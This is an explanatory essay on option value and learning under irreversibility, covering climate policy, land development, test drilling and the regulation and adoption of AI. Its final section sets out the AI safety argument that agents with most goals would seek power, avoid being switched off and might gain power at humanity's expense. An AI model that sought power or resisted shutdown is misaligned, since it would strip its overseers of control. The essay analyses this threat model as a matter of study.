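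Neither effect requires irreversibility. In the numerical example, x is either 1.15 or 0.8, and a signal shifts the probabilities from even to as much as 70:30. Gollier and colleagues solved the example with and without a rule that second-period consumption cannot be negative.

- With a at ½, the strongest signal cut first-period consumption from 10 to less than 2 under the rule, and by less without it.
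- With a at 1, learning had no effect until the probabilities reached about 55:45. Beyond that the rule began to bind, and consumption fell.
- With a at 2, learning raised consumption when there was no rule. Under the rule the two forces worked against each other. Making the signal a little stronger lowered consumption slightly when the probabilities were near 57:43 and raised it when they were near 67:33.

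Many climate models use logarithmic utility, which is the middle case, where a equals 1. Economists working with these models in the early 1990s found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy. Gollier and colleagues suggest that logarithmic utility, together with the absence of any irreversibility, may have produced this result.

They conclude that the precautionary principle, read as a claim about learning, holds under conditions that are "quite restrictive but plausible". Published estimates of *a* range from 0.1 to 100, and it would take a value of about 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. At that value, expecting better science is a reason to consume more now. For utility functions outside the family that includes the saver's, there is always one case where better information lowers early consumption and another where it raises it. Comparing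 *P* with 2*A* still determines the direction of the effect if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible levels.

The condition does not determine what to do about a particular risk. Narain and colleagues treat it, like Epstein's, as sufficient but not necessary, and the example with a = 2 supports them, since consumption fell over part of the range. The condition is also consistent with the Rio Declaration's wording, under which uncertainty is not an excuse for delay. A society with a = 2 should still limit its use of a harmful good, though somewhat less than if it expected to learn nothing. Gollier and colleagues suggest another defence of the precautionary principle, as a safeguard against opportunistic officials whom the public cannot monitor well.

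### A tipping point

In the models so far, damage grows smoothly with the stock of gas. Suppose instead that gas does no harm until the stock passes a threshold, and that passing it causes a permanent loss. The threshold is either at 12 or does not exist, with equal probability, and the benefits of emissions are the same as in the first model. If the government could reverse a crossing at no cost, it would emit 10 now and remove gas later if it had to. Since it can't, its best choice depends on the size of the loss.

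| Permanent loss | First-period emissions, no learning | First-period emissions, learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 6 | 7.3 |

With a loss of 30, a government that expects no news should risk crossing the threshold. Emitting 10 in both periods is worth 85 (100 less an expected loss of 15), while keeping the total at 12 is worth 84. A government that will learn before the second period whether the threshold exists should emit 7.3 now, then 10 if there is no threshold and 4.7 if there is one. This plan is worth 89.3. Emitting 10 now would not cross the threshold either, but it would leave room for only 2 more units, so a warning would come too late to be of much use.

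With a loss of 40, the government would stay below the threshold even if it expected no news, and the chance to learn lets it cut emissions a little less. The tipping point therefore strengthens the case for early cuts when a government would otherwise take the risk. In that case, as in the all-or-nothing choice over wild land, crossing the threshold makes later information worthless.

The effect of a possible catastrophe on the best level of emissions also depends on whether emissions make it more likely. If they don't, and the stock of gas doesn't affect its severity, a higher chance of catastrophe is a reason to emit more, because the later period in which the gas would do its ordinary harm may never come. If more gas makes the catastrophe more likely, cutting emissions reduces the danger. In Narain and Fisher's 1998 simulations, making the risk avoidable in this way weakened the effect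 of irreversible capital and strengthened that of irreversible gas. The risk that an ice sheet will collapse as the climate warms seems much closer to the avoidable case.

In later work, the threshold itself is the source of irreversibility. Pommeret and Prieur model a threshold beyond which nature permanently loses its capacity to absorb pollution. In *Optimal Emission Policy under the Risk of Irreversible Pollution*, Ayong Le Kama, Pommeret and Prieur (2011) study the best policy when the location of that threshold is unknown.

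### Estimates for present policy

There seems to be no estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much the prospect of learning should change current emissions. More recent modelling has concentrated on risk. Bauer et al. (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, point out that people in conventional climate-economy models cannot hedge against climate damage. Some economists instead treat climate policy as insurance against unlikely but extreme outcomes.

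Cutting emissions now insures against severe climate damage even if nobody will learn anything, so a high carbon price in a model with uncertain damage is not evidence of a large quasi-option value. To measure the effect of learning, a modeller has to run the same model with and without the expected information. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, reviewed the theory and concluded that neither uncertainty nor learning generally justifies emitting more or less today. Their effect depends on the costs and benefits over time, including the cost of removing greenhouse gases from the air and how much of its spending on clean plants a government would regret.

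## Test drilling: when finding out uses up the option

An oil company may have to drill wells in a wilderness, and build roads to reach them, before it can tell whether the oil there is worth the damage. This is learning by acting, which economists call dependent or endogenous learning. The information arrives only if someone takes part of the irreversible action, or arrives faster if they do. The governments in the climate models, by contrast, find out how harmful warming is however much gas they emit. The planner with the tract of wild land also learned by waiting, so leaving the land alone kept every option open without losing any information.

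### Time, research and development

A planner can learn about a tract of land in three ways. Some information arrives over time whatever the planner does, as crop prices change or more visitors come. Research, such as a survey of the plants, takes money and organisation but leaves the land intact. Developing part of the tract shows what the land yields and what clearing it destroys, but uses up that part.

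Research affects the decision about the land in the same way as the passage of time, because its findings do not depend on how much land the planner has cleared. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. They accept that research is costly and that nobody should pay more for it than it is worth, but they don't think this undermines their conclusions about quasi-option value. They also note that a plan to develop a tract may prompt people to study it. Even then, the information comes from the study rather than from the development.

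Fisher and Hanemann contrast drilling for oil off the coast of California with looking for medicinal uses of forest plants. People may not know whether the offshore rocks hold oil in commercial quantities, and a company can probably find out only by drilling exploratory wells. Biologists can study the plants without clearing any forest. People learn about the benefits of development from the wells and about the benefits of preservation from the biologists. Fisher and Hanemann note that botanists found the wild relative of corn in Jalisco through a deliberate search. They think most of the decisions to which economists have applied quasi-option value are like the forest case.

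This seems right about the value of unknown species, but less so about the damage that development does. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) gives the example of a forest where felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and felling more reveals more. Some effects of clearing appear only after some of the forest is cleared, just as some harms of a new technology may appear only in use.

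Graham-Tomasi points out that people may also learn more by conserving more. Botanists, for example, can study only the plants that remain. Such learning strengthens the case for leaving the land wild. If the chance of learning what the wild land is worth equals the share left wild, leaving the whole tract wild is still worth 20, but developing half of it is worth only 11.25, instead of the 15 it was worth when the planner was certain to learn the land's value.

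### Developing a little in order to learn

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, independently asked what follows if development is the only source of information. In that case, a planner who leaves the whole tract wild learns nothing, so developing at least a small part is better. Fisher and Hanemann rejected Freeman's other argument, about the sign of quasi-option value, but accepted this one and thought that it "surely requires no algebra".

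Some algebra does help to show what the test is worth. Suppose that no news comes with time, but that developing a fraction f of the wild land reveals which later payoff is coming. The fraction earns 5f in the first period. If the news is good, the planner develops the rest and collects the full 40. If it is bad, the planner stops and loses 30f. The expected value is

5f + ½ × 40 − ½ × 30f = 20 − 10f

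A test on one tenth of the tract is therefore worth 19. Developing the whole tract now is worth 10, and waiting without new information is worth 5, so the planner should run the test even though it irreversibly changes the land it uses.

Learning by test drilling costs 10f, where f is the fraction of the tract drilled, so testing a tenth of the tract costs 1. A planner who could commission a study instead should pay no more than 1 for it, though the study would be worth up to 10 if test drilling were not possible. If the same information will arrive free with time, waiting is worth 20 and the test is not worth running.

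A test can be worthwhile even if the test site loses money on average. Suppose the bad outcome is −60 instead of −30. Developing the whole tract now is then worth 5 + 20 − 30 = −5, so a planner who expects no news should leave the land wild for good, which is worth 0. Developing a tenth of the tract as a test loses 0.5 on average, but the planner then learns whether developing the rest would be profitable. Developing the other nine tenths only if it is profitable is worth ½ × 40 × 0.9 = 18, so the test is worth 17.5.

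Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano explain that the best policy is then to develop either the whole tract or the smallest plot possible. With the original wild-land payoffs, developing the smallest plot is worth almost 20 and is the better choice unless the first payoff exceeds 15, the same threshold as when the planner learned by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann therefore defined quasi-option value for a planner who has developed only the smallest plot, and it cannot be negative in this case either. In the published abstract, they call the positive sign "surprisingly robust". The case for avoiding development is less robust, though, because a planner who leaves everything wild now gets none of this value.

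Their main reply to Freeman and to Miller and Lad was that the right policy depends on how much land the planner must develop to learn, a relationship they call the "information production function". The test is worth 15 if the planner must develop half of the tract, but only 11 if the planner must develop nine tenths. If each extra plot reveals less than the one before, the best amount to develop may lie anywhere between the smallest plot and the whole tract.

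### A test that may not stay small

So far the test has used up only the land under it. Suppose instead that the road built for the test lets in settlers, and that with probability h they clear the rest of the tract before the planner can act on the result. The planner still earns 0.5 from the test site in the first period, but the whole tract is now developed and its later payoff averages 5. A test that gets out of hand in this way is worth 5.5, so the value of running the one-tenth test is

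(1 − h) × 19 + h × 5.5 = 19 − 13.5h

This is better than developing the whole tract at once, which is worth 10, only if h is below two thirds. The 13.5 is nine tenths of the quasi-option value of 15. If the settlers come, the planner learns about the other nine tenths of the tract too late to use the information.

The tolerance for risk is this high only because the test always gives the right answer. A test that is right three times out of four is worth 11.125 when it stays small, and is better than developing everything only while h is below 20 per cent.

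The calculation also assumes that the settlers are as likely to come when development pays as when it does harm. Their arrival matters only when development does harm, because otherwise the planner would have developed the rest anyway. Suppose the overall chance of losing control is 40 per cent. If the chance is the same in both cases, the test that is always right is worth 13.6. If control is lost only where development does harm, the chance in that case is 80 per cent and the test is worth 8.2, which is less than developing everything. A planner who judged the risk from the overall record of past tests could therefore underestimate it badly.

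When a test is too dangerous to run, the best alternative depends on the payoffs. In the original example, it is to develop the whole tract at once. If the bad outcome is −60 instead, a test that gets out of hand is worth −9.5, and running a test that has probability h of getting out of hand is worth 17.5 − 27h. The planner should then leave the land wild once h passes about 65 per cent.

### Testing value

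In Attanasi and Montesano's model, news arrives between the two periods with probability q even without development, and development adds to that chance. A planner who develops a share d of the tract learns the truth with probability q + λd, where λ measures how informative development is. They have in mind cases like oil, where a company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is any.

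Their payoffs are proportional to the area developed, so the wild-land example fits the model directly. The expected value of developing a share d in the first period is

5 + 5d + 15 × (1 − d) × (q + λd)

The first two terms are the value the planner would expect without any news, since the planner would then develop the rest later. The last term is the quasi-option value of the whole tract, multiplied by the share still wild and by the chance of learning.

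Attanasi and Montesano divide the value of information into two parts. Waiting value is how much the chance of free news adds to the value of the whole decision, when the planner makes the best choice with and without that chance. Testing value is the extra expected gain from also being able to learn by acting. If free news is certain, waiting value equals the value of information in the whole problem. For the wild land, this is 10, while the quasi-option value is 15.

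The table takes λ as 0.4, so that each tenth of the tract developed adds four percentage points to the chance of learning.

| Chance of free news | First share developed if testing is impossible | First share developed if testing is possible | Waiting value | Testing value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 92% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | All | 67% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | None | 42% | 1 | 1.04 | 2.04 |
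| 60% | None | 17% | 4 | 0.17 | 4.17 |

In the top two rows, being able to test leads the planner to develop less land now, which is Attanasi and Montesano's most surprising result. If free news is unlikely and delay is costly, a planner who cannot test should develop all the land now. A planner who can test is more likely to learn what the remaining land is worth, and so has a reason to hold some of it back. In the bottom two rows, the planner would wait if testing were impossible, and the chance to test leads to more development now.

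Land kept wild at first may still be developed later. In the 20 per cent row, the planner learns the truth a little under half the time, and half of that news is against development. A third of the tract therefore stays wild for good about 23 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time the planner develops it later. Attanasi and Montesano also consider cases where wild land is worth more than developed land on average in the later period. In those cases the planner keeps the land the test has not used unless the news favours development, so testing can save land in both periods.

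If development is no more informative than waiting (λ is at most q), having both sources of information never leads to less preservation than having neither. If development is more informative, having both can lead to less preservation. If the chance of learning is the same either way, a planner who learns by acting never preserves more than one who learns by waiting.

In this model, some development is not always best, even when developing is the only way to learn. If the bad outcome is again −60 and no information arrives without development, developing a share d is worth −5d + 20λd(1 − d), which is positive for a small plot only if λ is above one quarter. If developing a tenth of the tract gives less than a 2.5 per cent chance of learning, the planner should leave all of it wild. With λ at 0.4, the planner should develop about 19 per cent, but the gain is only 0.28. Fisher and Hanemann's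 reply to Freeman was therefore right, and it matters most when the first plots reveal little.

Two of Attanasi and Montesano's other claims conflict with their own formulas. Testing value rises with the chance of free news only while the planner would otherwise develop everything, but they state that it rises wherever it is positive. In the table, testing value falls from 1.04 to 0.17 between the last two rows, because a planner who will probably hear the news anyway gains little from a test. Where the planner would otherwise wait, more informative development cannot lower testing value, since the planner could develop the same share as before and have a better chance of learning, but they state that it does. Neither mistake affects their result about preservation.

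A planner may also learn from someone else's test. Attanasi and Montesano mention their earlier work on two decision-makers, in which testing value can be positive even for the one who preserves everything. Suppose two planners have similar tracts and a one-tenth test on either reveals the truth about both. The planner who runs the test gets 19 and the one who watches gets 20, so each prefers the other to go first.

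### Investing a little at a time

In a two-period model, the planner can test once and then must decide. Mathematicians have recently studied investors who can add to an irreversible investment at any time and who learn faster the more they have invested.

*An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) models a project that is either good, with a positive value, or bad, with a negative one. The investor, who discounts future gains, receives noisy information over time about which it is, and can raise the level of investment from 0 up to 1 but never lower it. An outsider sees only public information, such as the accounts of similar companies. An investor with a stake sees more, for example by attending a start-up's board meetings or by running some wind turbines before building others.

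Under certain conditions, the best policy is to invest gradually. The more an investor has already committed, the more confident they must be that the project is good before investing more. When good news raises their confidence above this threshold, they invest just enough to raise the threshold to match, then wait. After bad news, they invest nothing more but cannot recover what they have already committed.

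In one of their examples, the project breaks even on average if it has a 50 per cent chance of being good, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and a fully committed investor learns ten times as fast as an outsider. If investing had no effect on learning, someone who learned at the outsider's speed should wait until 74 per cent sure that the project is good and then invest everything. Someone who learned at the faster speed should wait until 94 per cent sure, because more news would come soon. When investing does speed up learning, the investor should make the first small commitment when between 50 and 74 per cent sure, and the last at 94 per cent. The threshold rises because an early commitment brings better information about all the investment still to come, and after the last commitment there is no more investment to make.

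The value of this problem minus its value with learning fixed at the current speed plays the same role as testing value. Ekström and colleagues found a case where this difference is large enough that the investor should make the first commitments even when the project is more likely to lose money than to make it. The same reasoning justified the test site with an average loss of 0.5.

But gradual investment is not always best. The proof requires the threshold to rise with the level of investment, and Ekström and colleagues give an example where their calculated threshold falls over part of the range. Whether it rises depends on how each extra commitment changes the speed of learning. Fisher and Hanemann's reply to Freeman similarly depended on the information production function.

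Tolonen-Weckström (2026), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, studies an investor who buys a company in equal stakes. Each purchase gives the investor access to some of the company's past records, so the investor learns in jumps instead of at a faster rate. The best policy is again to buy each stake when confidence reaches a threshold, and no stake has a higher threshold than the last. In an example with ten stakes, where the company is worth either 1 or −1, the last threshold is 74 per cent. If the records are extensive enough, the first three stakes are worth buying at a confidence below 50 per cent.

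Tolonen-Weckström also found that the investor should buy sooner when public information is noisier, because the records are then a more important source of information. Dividing the purchase into more, smaller stakes lowers the thresholds.

Both models allow only two possible values for the project, and in both a small commitment grows only if the investor chooses to add to it. They therefore leave out the danger, illustrated by the settlers, that a small commitment will grow without the investor's choosing. Their case for starting early applies only where the investor can control how large the commitment becomes.

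### Options and learning as rivals

If the planner learns by waiting, developing an extra hectare only reduces the land on which the planner can use new information, but if the planner learns by developing, it also raises the chance of getting that information. In Attanasi and Montesano's model, the chance of learning is q + λd and the land left is 1 − d, where d is the share of land developed. The planner's gain from learning depends on the product of the two, so it is zero if either is zero.

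The prospect of better information then has no fixed effect on how many options the planner should keep open. For the wild land, the best first share to develop is

½ + (⅓ − q) ÷ 2λ

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. More informative development (a higher λ) moves the answer towards one half from either side. With a 20 per cent chance of free news, doubling λ from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the share developed now from 67 to 58 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the share from 29 to 33 per cent. A planner who would otherwise have developed everything should respond to a better test by keeping more of the land, and one who would otherwise have waited should respond by giving more of it up.

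## Adopting AI: whether to wait for evidence of harm or to learn from use

The prospect of learning gives a planner a reason to leave wild land alone if the learning comes from waiting, but a reason to clear some of it if the learning comes only from development. Economists who write about artificial intelligence disagree about which case applies to it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause has value as a way of learning only if people would find out more about AI's harms during it.

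### A disaster that may or may not come

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a rate of λ a year. Any sector using the new technology then suffers damage every year, and with probability η that sector cannot switch back.

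In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers μ regardless of how many sectors have switched. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before most of the economy has adopted it.

The planner should switch a sector once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

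Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

Q_O and Q_N are the yearly outputs of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, ρ is the discount rate, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The term μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose for good, which is the old technology's output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

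Irreversibility is the only reason for delay. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it produced more than the old one. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in D. Those with the least to lose should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example uses an initial μ of 20 per cent, a λ of 5 per cent and an η of one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. They try two growth rates for the new technology, 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. Their formula gives the following shares.

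| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, after about nine years instead of eighteen, because it overtakes the old one sooner. But it should then spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so it increases each year in a sector that cannot switch back. Growth also offsets discounting. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that starts at £1 a year has a present value of £71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and £500 if it grows by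 3.8 per cent. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, so a short delay loses only a small share of their total value.

### How far to trust the numbers

The example shows how the model works and is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman reached the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk, about 10 per cent, in a survey of AI experts. The second result also depends heavily on the growth rate being close to the discount rate. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero, because the model adds up losses over an endless future in which nobody finds a remedy.

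The assumption that damage grows with capability matters even more. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the calculation with fixed damage. Adoption is then much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up, because output eventually outgrows the damage. Even when damage grows, faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the feared harms of generative AI mostly grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less clearly true of students using chatbots to avoid writing essays.

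These paths assume a planner who counts all the damage. Firms that bear only part of it would switch too early, and perhaps in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator could improve on this outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

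### Harm that shows only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, accepts the logic of their model but not its account of learning. Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning" because it assumes that people can discover harm without using the technology. In Gans's own model, the planner learns from the technology's use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that uses it in the first. The final version appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

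Suppose that using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 30 in each. With no discounting and no learning, the planner should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one third. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimistic planner, who puts that probability at 25 per cent, and a pessimistic one, who puts it at 36 per cent. A planner who learns by waiting knows for certain by the second period whether AI is harmful.

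| How the planner learns | Reversible, optimist | Reversible, pessimist | Irreversible, optimist | Irreversible, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | All | None | All | None |
| By waiting | All | None | None | None |
| By acting | All | All | 75% | 44% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay belongs in the middle row, on the irreversible side. If adoption is reversible, learning by waiting gives no reason to delay, just as it gave the planner none when wild land could be restored at no cost.

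Gans's case for speed is strongest in the bottom row, on the reversible side. The pessimist expects to lose 0.8 in the first period by adopting AI everywhere. But AI has a 64 per cent chance of proving safe and yielding 10 in the second period, and if it proves harmful the planner stops using it. Adoption is therefore worth 5.6 on average, and it remains worthwhile until the probability of harm reaches one half. The optimist would adopt AI everywhere even without learning, and learning strengthens the case.

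If nobody can undo adoption, the best first share is

½ + (10 − 30H) ÷ 40H

where H is the probability of harm. The trade-off is the same as in test drilling, so the optimist should hold some sectors back, and the pessimist should adopt AI in some that would otherwise have gone without it. The pessimist's reason disappears once H passes about 38 per cent. Gans's 2024 draft puts this limit at 43 per cent, but its calculation leaves out the comparison with never adopting AI at all.

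Gans also points out that preparing for harm can replace learning about it. If better cyber-security and retraining schemes cut the damage from 30 to 20, the pessimist would adopt AI even without expecting to learn anything, because the expected damage would be only 7.2.

### How large a trial has to be

The advice to adopt AI widely depends on Gans's assumption that a trial covering 1 per cent of the economy has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing harm. Suppose instead that a tiny trial would always expose any harm. The pessimist would then expect 6.4 from the trial and 5.6 from adopting AI everywhere, so the trial would be better even if adoption were reversible. If adoption were irreversible, the optimist would expect 7.5 from the trial and only 5.3 from adopting AI in three quarters of the economy. Only an optimist who could reverse adoption should still adopt AI everywhere at once.

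*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an AI system to a limited number of users before a general release, which is known as beta testing. The chance that this test produces information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of test users, κ is the number needed for certainty and α is below 1. A lower α makes a small test more likely to produce information. If n is 1 per cent of κ, the chance is 10 per cent when α is ½ and 63 per cent when α is 0.1. This formula has the same role as Fisher and Hanemann's information production function for wild land.

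They recommend that a regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to general release or must go through a limited test, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Taxes on expected or actual harm would not work as well, because developers may be more optimistic than the public and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. A developer who is sure that a system is safe will not expect to pay the tax.

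*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) favours making developers liable for harm after the fact over banning technologies in advance, but liability deters only developers who think that harm is possible. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to companies.

### Company pilots

Companies face a smaller version of the same decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices: installing AI throughout a business now, running a pilot, or waiting. A firm's gain from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the best AI available. Skill starts at 0.8 and quality at 1, and full installation costs 2, in arbitrary units. A firm that installs AI now benefits immediately and gains 0.2 in skill, but its system may capture only a fifth of later improvements. A pilot costs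 0.12, brings no immediate benefit and adds 0.4 to skill. A firm that ran a pilot or waited can decide whether to install the next generation of AI after seeing it.

Suppose that quality will average 1.8 in the second period. With Tewari's discount factor of 0.95, the three choices are worth the following.

| Quality of AI in the second period | Install now | Run a pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
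| 1.8 for certain | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 or 2.6, equally likely | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Greater uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and the pilot, because the firm can decline to install AI if quality stays at 1 and gains more if it reaches 2.6. It doesn't change the value of installing now, which depends only on average quality. The effect on waiting underlies the Dixit–Pindyck option value. Tewari adds that uncertainty can also be a reason to spend money now, provided the spending is small and the skill it builds will still be useful later.

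Faster progress can also favour delay in this model. Tewari's own calculations use a continuous range of outcomes. In them, raising expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 increases the pilot's value from 0.12 to 0.73, but the value of installing now only from −0.10 to 0.02. This resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's result, but the cause here is obsolescence rather than damage. If the installed system captured four fifths of later improvements, installing now would be worth 0.36 at an expected quality of 1.8, and would be better than the pilot in Tewari's calculations.

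Tewari says little about harm to anyone outside the firm. The pilot builds an amount of skill that the firm knows in advance. It does not reveal whether AI is dangerous, so its value is not a testing value. Tewari notes that waiting is worth less if competitors can take a firm's customers in the meantime. The figures are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

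A 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which Tewari cites, suggests that some firms wait. Firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait.

### Which harms a test can find

Dangerous abilities are the best candidates for testing before general release. Developers can hire experts to attack a system (red-teaming) or give it to a limited group of users. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to provide information about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that, when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks.

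Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a different view in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology, but thought the only appropriate response was "to ship product and learn". That argument is weak for these two harms. People would learn from a successful attack, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, and experts can often find out what a system can do without an attack.

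Limited trials can also reveal where AI makes work worse. Tewari cites field experiments published in 2025 and 2026 in which AI raised productivity on some tasks and lowered performance on others. The researchers learned this from the participating workers, without needing economy-wide adoption.

Tests are less useful when the harm depends on how large numbers of people respond. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. Such tests can detect the direct effects of AI on its users, but not what happens once everybody has adapted to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave after its release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education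 and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

Neither headline recommendation is enough for schools. Gans uses them as an example of a harm that a laboratory would misjudge, since AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students but later give them more personal teaching. Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots even once they are known to harm learning. If both are right, schools belong in the bottom row of the table above, on the irreversible side, where the best policy is to adopt AI in some places and hold it back in others. Comparing the two groups of schools would also make any harm easier to detect.

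Experience with older technologies suggests that people often learn about harm from use, and that whether they can then change course depends on the alternatives. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans gives the example of Thomas Midgley, the chemist who invented both the refrigerant freon, which damaged the ozone layer, and anti-knock petrol, which spread lead pollution. Governments were able to move people to costlier substitutes for both. Petrol cars were much harder to replace, although scientists had known for decades that they polluted more than electric ones. Light-water nuclear reactors, which had become dominant partly because they suited submarines, were also hard to replace. Gans's paper on learning about harms therefore recommends public support for several kinds of AI, so that people have something to switch to. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* gives a reason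 for favouring the leading technology instead, because more research may improve it until its benefits outweigh any harm it does.

Learning from use also requires someone ready to act on what they learn. In Gans's model, the planner withdraws AI as soon as a sign of harm appears, and that sign is never a false alarm. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments will probably be too late if they start building the capacity to respond only when the risks are unmistakable. This objection applies to waiting too, since Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also reacts at once when a disaster strikes.

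### Caps that rise with the evidence

Some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from scale with learning from the passage of time, which earlier economic models of technology regulation had kept apart. In its model, a firm learns in both ways, and neither can fully replace the other. The firm can never scale back, and it gains more than society does if the technology is good or loses less if it is bad.

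Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on the scale of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows. It adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, and the firm may stay below it. The regulator does not need to know what the firm has learned. A firm with these incentives is keener than society to scale up, so if it goes more slowly than the cap allows, society gains from the delay too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm might be learning in private. They do not calculate what the cap should be for AI.

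They also think the 2023 letter's call for a pause now seems premature, because by June 2026 more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. This lack of harm is reasonable evidence about harms that show up quickly at a large scale, but much weaker evidence about slow ones, such as the effect on children who began using chatbots at school after the letter appeared.

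## An agent with a randomly drawn goal: what power-seeking theorems say about options and information

In the cases so far, the people choosing knew what they wanted but were unsure about the world. Writers on AI safety ask what we can predict about an agent whose goal we don't know. One answer is that, for most goals, the agent would seek power, partly by keeping its options open. The calculations behind this answer resemble those for quasi-option value, even when the agent itself has nothing left to learn.

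### The argument from most goals

An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, and money, information and computing power also help with many goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called staying switched on and acquiring these resources convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them. He also argued that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, so a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal.

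Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the steps from this claim to danger. If most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, developers can't be very confident before releasing it that training has removed the tendency. A power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities might then gain power at humanity's expense. The mathematical work has concentrated on the starting claim, that agents with most goals would choose power.

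### Two doors

A small example shows how this claim relates to learning. An agent must go through one of two doors and cannot come back. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a choice between B and C. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal treats the values of the three outcomes to the agent as independent random numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

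If the agent knows its goal, it goes right unless A is the best of the three outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right two times in three. Averaged over all the goals it might have, the left door is worth ½ and the right door is worth ⅔, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know its goal either, but will learn it after going through a door. It will then pick the better of B and C, so the right door is still worth ⅔ on average, and the left door is still worth ½. If the agent will never learn its goal, it can only guess between B and C, and both doors are worth ½.

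| When the agent learns its goal | Value of the left door | Value of the right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing a door | ½, averaged over goals | ⅔, averaged over goals | Right, two times in three |
| After choosing a door | ½ | ⅔ | Always right |
| Never | ½ | ½ | Indifferent |

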